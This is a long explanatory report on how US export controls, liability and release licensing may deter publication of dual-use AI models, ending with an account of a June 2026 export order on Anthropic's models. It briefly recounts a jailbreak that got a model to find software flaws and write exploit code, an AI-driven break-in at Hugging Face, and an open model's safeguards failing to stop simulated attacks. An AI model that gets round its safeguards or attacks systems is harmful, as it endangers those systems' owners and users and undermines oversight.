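# How export controls, liability and licensing could deter the release of dual-use AI models

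## What does it mean for a law to chill the release of an AI model?

A dual-use AI model is one whose capabilities serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a company can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own code, and a criminal can use the same model to break into someone else's. Governments have three main legal instruments for limiting the harmful uses. Export controls require government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign persons. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, either only when the responsible party was careless (negligence) or regardless of how careful it was (strict liability). A release license is government permission that a developer must have before it releases a model at all. All three can prevent releases that would have done great damage. They can also prevent releases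 that would have done more good than harm, and the loss of those releases is called a chilling effect.

US policy has used a narrower definition of dual use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if safeguards made it refuse such requests. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, restated the definition. President Trump rescinded the order in January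 2025.

### From hosted access to open weights

A developer mainly releases or withholds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send in questions and get answers back, and the provider can monitor, change or end the use. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this is less than "open source" usually promises, because most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, and nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them.

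A developer has many options between open release and withholding a model entirely. It can give the weights only to vetted researchers. It can also stage the release, releasing components gradually so that problems have time to appear before access widens.

Publication differs from the other options mainly in limiting what the developer can do afterwards. NTIA lists three consequences. Users can retrain the model on new data, either to adapt it to a language or a hospital's records or to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see what users do, and cannot withdraw the weights because people who have downloaded a copy can pass it on. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps their data private but also hides any misuse. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so there was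 no central site from which to remove it.

Published weights are not equally useful to everyone who can download them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is having the hardware, skill and documentation to use it. The paper estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 upfront, excluding servers. A small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

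How much a release matters also depends on how good open models already are. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. The paper also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

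### Three meanings of "license"

The word "license" causes confusion in this field because it has three meanings. An export license is government permission to send something abroad or to a foreign person. A release license is government permission to release a model to anyone, including people at home. A copyright license is granted by the developer to users and sets the terms on which they may copy and modify the weights.

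Developers sometimes ban harmful uses in the copyright license or in a separate acceptable use policy, but these bans are weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the permissive licenses common in open software grant broad, unconditional rights and so leave little legal room for restrictions on use. Even where a ban is valid, an open developer has few ways to see how people use its model on their own machines, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that many open developers would face substantial legal barriers to enforcing one. Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's terms prohibited military use. So a developer that owes the government a duty to control its users cannot meet that duty by adding a clause to the copyright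 license.

### What counts as a chill

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a US Supreme Court case about a man who had sent hundreds of frightening messages to a musician, Justice Elena Kagan explained how a ban on threats can silence people who are not making threats. They may be unsure whether a statement counts as a threat, fear that a court will get it wrong, or want to avoid legal costs. The Court therefore required proof that the speaker had at least recklessly disregarded the risk that the words would be taken as a threat. It accepted that some dangerous speakers would escape punishment as a result, and nearly every proposal to make rules on AI release less chilling involves the same trade-off.

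Courts have not worked out how to measure a law's chilling effect. According to *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never settled what a person must show to prove that a law chills speech, and its doctrines against vague laws and overbroad laws don't require proof that anyone actually kept quiet. This may be a sensible way to protect speech, but it doesn't help determine how many AI models a law has kept off the market. Judges' many statements that laws chill conduct are not evidence of that number either.

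The legal doctrine of chilling effects may not apply to AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear but would still build speech protections into any licensing scheme. In policy debates, a rule is also said to have a chilling effect when it deters lawful conduct that would benefit society, beyond the conduct it is meant to stop. This wider meaning applies whether or not the First Amendment protects models.

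A law can deter the release of an AI model in four ways. The developer may withhold the model, delay it, release a weaker version, or release it to fewer people, for example by offering hosted access instead of open weights or by limiting access to vetted users. Critics of regulation mention withholding most often, but the other three may be more common, and they are harder to detect because the developer still releases a model.

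In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks describes two cases from 2025 in which a developer limited or delayed the open release of its models. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and previously led public policy for Stability AI, a company known for an open image generator. OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in half a decade, and approved it in part because it was less capable than the company's closed models. Two days later, it released the stronger GPT-5 for hosted use only. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones behind a paywall, citing "novel safety concerns". These cases involve a weaker release, a later one and a possibly narrower one, but they don't show whether any law played a part. Both companies spoke of uncertain risks, and a developer can hold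 back a model because it fears doing harm or would rather charge for access, without considering legal consequences.

### The release decision

A simple model of the choice helps to keep these motives apart. The developer compares publishing the weights with its best alternative, usually selling hosted access. Let G be the private gain from publishing over and above hosted access, C the cost of complying with the rules, p the probability of a penalty or judgment, and L its amount. A developer that cares only about the average outcome publishes if

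G > C + p × L

In a hypothetical case, publishing a model's weights is worth an extra $20 million to the developer, compliance costs $2 million, and there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss in court. The expected legal cost is $10 million, so the developer expects to gain $8 million and publishes. If the chance is 3%, the expected legal cost is $30 million, so the developer expects to lose $12 million and withholds the weights. The break-even chance is 1.8%, but no lawyer could confidently estimate the chance of such a loss for a new kind of harm.

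Whether withholding a model counts as a chill depends on how its release would affect people other than the developer. Suppose the release would bring them $100 million in benefits and $30 million in expected harm, counting only the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Withholding the model then leaves them $70 million worse off, which is a chill. If the expected harm were $150 million instead, withholding would leave them $50 million better off and would be the deterrence that lawmakers intended. The developer's own gains and losses are the same in both cases, so the decision to withhold does not by itself show which one has occurred.

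The law in this example deters release even though it is not excessive. With a 3% chance of a $1 billion loss, the developer expects to pay $30 million, which equals the expected harm. It withholds the model because it would pay for all of the harm but collect only $20 million of the $120 million in total benefits.

The same calculation applies to the other forms of chilling, because a developer can compare several versions of a release. Suppose that removing the model's most dangerous cyber skills would cut the gain to $12 million and the chance of the loss to 0.5%. After $2 million for compliance and $5 million in expected legal cost, $5 million would remain, so the developer would publish this weaker version even though it would not publish the full model.

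The three instruments affect different terms of the inequality. Liability changes p and L. Export controls and release licenses add to C, because applications take staff and time. They also penalize publishing without permission, and a refusal rules out release however large G is. A safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions, lowers p but usually raises C.

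If G is negative, the developer keeps its weights private under any law, and repealing the law would not produce a release. A law can therefore chill only the releases that a developer would otherwise have wanted to make. Gupta, Fuller and Speer (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, explain that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and that competition among those hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing, which helps customers but hurts a developer that hoped to charge more. The paper also reports that the leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. However, a developer can also benefit when others build on its work, and Brooks's AI Frontiers essay counts more than 140,000 published derivatives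 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

### Why an unclear rule can deter as much as a strict one

In the example, the developer knew its chance of incurring the loss. Suppose a new statute requires "reasonable care", and the developer thinks courts are equally likely to read the phrase leniently, for a 1% chance of the loss, or strictly, for a 3% chance. The average is 2%, so the expected legal cost is $20 million. That is $2 million more than the developer expects to gain from releasing the model, so it withholds it. If the legislature had written the lenient reading into the statute, the developer would have released the model. If courts eventually adopt the lenient reading, the law will have deterred a release that it never penalized.

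According to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia, the Supreme Court struck down loyalty oaths for Washington state employees in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964) because the employees could not tell what they were swearing to, and it observed that the threat of sanctions may deter people almost as strongly as the sanctions themselves.

Baker, Harel and Kugler argued in a 2004 article, based on behavioral research and their own experiment, that a sanction deters more when its size or probability is uncertain, even if the expected sanction stays the same. They saw this as an advantage because it increases deterrence without raising the expected sanction. But when conduct is partly beneficial, the added deterrence can also prevent some of the benefits.

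Companies may respond differently from experimental subjects, and the kind of uncertainty they face matters. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) modeled parties that care only about average outcomes. Uncertainty about what the law requires makes these parties worse off if larger departures from the rule bring a higher chance of enforcement or a higher penalty. Uncertainty about the chance of detection, or about the size of the penalty for reasons unrelated to the law, leaves them no better or worse off. If they act only after a cautious regulator has approved, they benefit from unclear law. Because release licenses also require advance approval, this last result is a reason not to assume that vagueness chills releases equally under every legal instrument.

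Uncertainty can also fail to deter. If the developer's break-even point were 2.5% instead of 1.8%, it would publish under the same uncertainty between 1% and 3%, even in the case where a clear strict rule would have stopped it.

For AI models, the uncertainty is often concentrated at a particular size, because many rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set number of operations used in training. Brooks calls this a regulatory cliff because a developer below the threshold is exempt, while one above it faces liability of unknown extent under standards drawn mainly from the practices of closed companies. Some developers would probably stay just under the threshold and release a smaller model than they could have.

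### The claim that open developers bear more of the burden

Brooks argues more broadly that all three instruments weigh more heavily on developers who publish weights, because they don't keep control of their models. A company that hosts its model can refuse customers in a forbidden country, filter requests, repair a fault after release and suspend an abusive account. It can therefore comply more easily with export controls, licensing conditions and uncertain liability rules. A developer that has published its weights has none of these abilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had already argued that duties covering downstream use are difficult, "if not impossible", for open developers to meet.

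The point about custody is right, but it applies only to duties that continue after release, and a rule may contain few of those. A requirement to test a model before release and record the reasons for releasing it burdens an open developer about as much as a closed one, and Brooks himself describes such obligations as relatively straightforward. Custody may also be a burden, since a company that could have cut off a dangerous user may have to explain why it did not. The claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each legal instrument.

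Export controls complicate the idea of chilling a model's release. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a 2025 US rule on model weights let developers publish open weights without a license, on the grounds that the economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could therefore need a license to send closed weights abroad but not to post its weights publicly. The Commerce Department moved to withdraw the rule in May 2025, before it had much effect.

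## Can export controls reach an AI model that has been published?

Current US export controls mostly do not apply to a published AI model. Once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, those weights fall outside the export rules, and nobody needs a license to send them abroad. The rules can still cover weights that a developer has kept private, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to hosted access as well. Export law may therefore place the fewest restrictions on the kind of release that gives up the most control over a model.

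### What the law covers

The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls commercial items that also have military or similar uses. Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the act's drafters left it broad so that agencies could interpret it expansively. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

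An "item" under these regulations can be a physical good, software or technology, and technology includes information needed to develop or use another controlled item. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number and its own license requirements. An American item not on the list is still subject to controls on particular users and uses. Commerce therefore has some power over model weights even when no entry mentions them.

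Before BIS adds an emerging technology to the list, the act requires it to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test, and that this is why agencies had imposed so few. The existing controls were narrow and covered only closed models.

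BIS usually changes its requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license for a specific export. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June 2026 order against the AI company Anthropic was also an is-informed letter. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce cited its powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licenses under a rule on military-intelligence uses.

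These letters make it hard for developers to estimate their legal risk. A developer can read the whole Control List, find nothing that applies to its model, and still receive a letter the day after release. Because the letters are confidential, other developers may never learn which capability worried the government.

### The exclusion for published software

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software. Software counts as published if the public can obtain it and pass it on freely, regardless of how dangerous it is. Weights on a public download site generally qualify, although a copyright license that limited who could receive copies might put that in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information and suggests that it gave Anthropic a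 plausible defense. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic's customers could use the models but not obtain copies.

Suppose the Commerce Department has told a laboratory in California that it needs a license to export a certain model's weights to any foreign person. The laboratory would need a license to email the weights to a partner in Toronto, even if the partner kept them on one secure server. If the weights were already on a public website, the laboratory or anyone else could send the partner a link without a license.

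The exclusion for published software does not clearly settle whether the laboratory could lawfully post the weights on the website. The weights are still unpublished when the upload begins, so Commerce could argue that the upload is itself an export to every country with internet access. The laboratory could answer that the exclusion makes little sense if publishing the software is illegal. If the laboratory had received a letter from Commerce, a cautious lawyer would not advise it to test the question.

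One practical reason for the exclusion is that a license requirement can't keep weights from foreigners who can already download them, so it would mostly burden people who obey the law. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Foreign governments could still get the weights through theft or intermediaries, and the controls would do little about misuse at home. The essay instead proposes that developers assess each model's risks under independent oversight and restrict the most dangerous models to vetted researchers.

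Export controls on hosted access could even encourage open releases. In the earlier example, the developer withheld the weights because publishing was worth $20 million more than hosted access but carried $32 million in expected legal and compliance costs. If an export rule then cut $15 million from its hosted sales abroad, the advantage of publishing would rise to $35 million, and the developer would publish even though its risk of liability had not changed. This effect is probably weak for the leading American companies, which earn far more from hosted access than they could from publishing. It matters more for a smaller developer that is close to indifferent between the two.

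Developers also can't assume the exclusion is permanent. The Berman Amendment, part of the main statute on economic sanctions, bars the government from restricting "informational materials". The Harvard essay points out that export control law has no equivalent. The exclusion for published software is only a regulation, so Commerce could narrow it without asking Congress, as it long did for encryption software. A company that starts training a model today can't be sure it will be free to publish the weights when training ends.

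### Sharing weights before publication

The exclusion offers much less protection while a model is still private. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Foreign persons don't include citizens or lawful permanent residents, but they do include an engineer on a work visa, even one who helped train the model.

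The rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that computers execute and people can't easily read. Model weights are at least as hard to read, so a developer could argue that the rule does not apply to them either. According to the Harvard essay, though, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. But BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one if it reveals no technology. So a laboratory could reduce its exposure by limiting which employees can open or copy the files.

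Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. Over time, it would make foreign talent harder to recruit. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* notes that international teams built many of today's most advanced models, and that contributors on several continents often maintain open-source frameworks. Such a group may share unfinished versions of a model for months before releasing it.

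If Commerce controlled those weights, the group could avoid the problem by publishing every version immediately, but it could not test them in private first. The law also makes the more careful procedure harder when a developer wants to stage a release. The developer may need a license for each trusted foreign researcher it asks to look for dangerous capabilities before publication, but it may need none if it skips this step and publishes.

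For now, this problem is only a possibility for most developers. The Control List had an entry for model weights for almost two years but no longer does, so if a developer needed a license, the reason would usually be a letter from the government, a prohibited use or a prohibited recipient.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia.

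The rule also created classification 4E091, the first entry on the Control List for the weights of advanced general-purpose models. The E stands for technology, so the rule classified weights as technology rather than as something more like object code. The Japanese company TIMEWELL puts the threshold for control at about 10^26 training operations. Developers could not export the weights of models above that threshold to the arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of the close allies could store such weights, and their data centers had to meet strict security standards.

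The rule left out open weights. It reportedly also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. If so, each stronger open release would have ended controls on the closed models it surpassed. With open models a few months behind, a closed model might not have stayed under export controls for long.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. One version of the announcement said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" one. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025, but both dates are too early.

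The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the matter a year later. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the rule counted as a rule too, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Commerce had not done so, which left companies relying on a legally doubtful promise.

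The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that a rule published on November 19, 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists other deletions, including the definition of "model weights" and a provision that had extended American control to some weights produced abroad. The control on weights was therefore in the regulations for 22 months, and the government never enforced it.

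An unenforced rule can still affect behavior. In June 2025, an adviser told a government advisory committee that she would still advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say*, 2025). She noted that senior officials had promised more enforcement and higher penalties for export violations. Her remarks are direct evidence that legal uncertainty makes companies more cautious. However, she mostly advised smaller companies on electronics, computing and telecommunications items, and the rule did not cover open weights, so her remarks don't show that the rule deterred anyone from publishing a model.

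### Is remote use an export?

Before June 2026, BIS generally treated remote computing as a service outside the export regulations. A foreign customer uses a hosted model without ever receiving its weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

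National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* quotes an earlier BIS statement expressing concern that China could undermine the chip controls by renting computing power. The article interprets this as an admission that the chip rules did not cover rentals. BIS tried to cover some rentals indirectly through the Diffusion Rule, which presumed that certain rentals to Chinese AI developers would result in an unauthorized export of weights, since a customer that trains a model on a rented machine can transfer the weights to its home country.

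In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled American technology by people abroad. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

One of the two main arguments for treating use of a hosted model as an export under existing law is that a foreign company could obtain part of what the weights contain by querying the model at length, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues against this by analogy with software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of slow and imperfect extraction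 doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a hosted model.

The other argument is that a model's explanation of how to build or use a controlled cyberweapon may be technology under the regulations, and the user plainly receives that explanation. This theory is stronger, but it only supports controlling particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would also have to show that the company's filters can't reliably block dangerous answers. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, summarizes the broader case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That may justify a new rule on hosted access, but it does not show that the old rules already covered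 it.

The November 2026 rule extends controls on remote access to chips by regulating the equipment. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply computing power above a set level to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a way around existing limits on chips and servers. The rule does not specify whether querying a hosted model is an export.

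Controls on chips are also one of the few ways export law can affect a model after publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work once the weights are out, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate because large models need high-end chips to run. A chip shortage could keep a foreign organization from running thousands of copies at once, but it would do little against a criminal who needs one copy of a small model that runs on a personal computer.

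### Are model weights protected speech?

If Commerce removed the exclusion and required a license to publish weights, developers would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. After reports that Commerce was considering export controls on certain AI systems, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned in a comment to the government that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", as quoted in Lawfare. The groups relied on court decisions, several of them about encryption, that treated source code as speech.

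Those decisions may not extend to weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting weights targets what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposing view, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to be "pure speech" themselves.

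If courts treated a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on pure speech, the government would have to show that the ban served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. If they treated it as a rule about a tool's function, the government would only have to show that the ban served an important interest and fit that interest reasonably closely. Preventing serious cyberattacks would probably count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the ban restricted more than it needed to. A ban on one model that testers had found unusually dangerous would be easier to defend than a ban on every model above a compute threshold. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

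Licensing raises a further problem because it stops publication before any court has considered the case. The leading precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a censorship board to approve films before theaters could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short fixed period, that it must go to court and prove its case to stop a film, and that the court must rule promptly.

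A release license along these lines would give Commerce, say, 30 days to review a set of weights. If Commerce did nothing, the developer could publish, and if it objected, it would have to persuade a judge. Under an is-informed letter, by contrast, the restriction begins immediately and the company has to apply for permission or sue. Vagle's proposal to build speech protections into any licensing scheme would also have a practical benefit, because deadlines and a government burden of proof reduce the delay and uncertainty that discourage developers from releasing a model. But a dangerous model could then become public because an agency missed a deadline or could not prove its suspicions in time.

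### Proposals against Chinese open models

American export law is even less able to control models from abroad, such as the leading Chinese ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations will be on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes these statements as a coordinated signal. It also cites a report in which a source close to the administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

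The statements came after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights the company planned to publish on July 27. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports how the model performed when British and American government testers assessed its cyber skills. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, which covered 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the closed models' results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them.

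The measures discussed in Washington differ in what they would restrict. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Listing Moonshot could cut it off from American chips and software and make its next model harder to build, but would not stop an American company from downloading Kimi K3. Sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with Moonshot, though someone who downloaded free weights might invoke the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley went further and would have banned both the import of AI models from China and the export of American ones to it, including open models, according to the earlier Just Security essay on open-source models.

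A ban on imports would also stop beneficial uses. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren recounts that the model helped Hugging Face examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

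An essay in Just Security predicts that restricting American open models would push governments, universities and startups that can't afford to build their own models toward Chinese ones, and would probably not slow Chinese progress. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models do.

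Uren notes reports that the Chinese government is itself considering export controls on new open-weight models. Until now it has promoted AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies have used open releases to win acceptance abroad. Uren expects that to change as the models become more dangerous, because users can quickly remove their safeguards and the government is unlikely to tolerate the resulting disorder for long.

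Chinese controls could stop the release of stronger open models, though they could not recall weights that are already public. That would weaken the argument that American restrictions are pointless because a Chinese substitute is always available. Without a comparable Chinese model, a new American open model would add more to what both attackers and defenders could do, so deterring its release would prevent more harm but also give up more benefit.

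## What did the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models stop?

The order barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to its two newest models without a license. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The one meant for the general public stayed off for almost 19 days. Both models were hosted services, so the order cut off access to them but did not block the publication of any weights.

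### From launch to restored access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, for defending software against attack.

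Amazon researchers soon found a partial way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After tense calls between the company and the White House, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on June 12. The letter required a license before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users the same day.

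Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that a second letter let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, and that this covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Although the license requirement had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on June 30 on when the other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, could use Mythos 5 again.

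The letter that ended the order came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Why lawyers called the order new

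Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows it to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows it to send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will end up with an item.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, since the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. To count as technology, the models had to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one. Commerce also treated access to a hosted model as an export, contrary to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on the bureau's website.

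The order's geographic reach was also unusual. Commerce used a provision about the intelligence services of certain countries to require a license for every foreign person, so a programmer in Canada needed the same permission as a Chinese military officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. It also suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was trying to control dangerous outputs rather than claim power over AI models generally. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter named the two models and did not mention individual outputs.

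On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice steps that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether comparable models, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted.

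In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). This explains BIS's usual practice with such letters, but it doesn't answer the House members' question. Commerce had also relied on the emerging-technology provision, and the steps the members asked about come from that provision.

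Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government over the order on June 23. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the export control statute. It also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects from sanctions.

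Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. So no court decided whether using a hosted model is an export, and Commerce can still make the same claim about another company's model.

### The government's case and the critics' case

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 but with a set of safeguards, and outside researchers had just bypassed one of them. The government feared that this jailbreak gave the public a way to use Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but officials maintained that it unlocked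 dangerous cyber capabilities.

Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports the administration's account, given by the presidential adviser David Sacks, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

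Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a further concern, that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy it through distillation. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass. But Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

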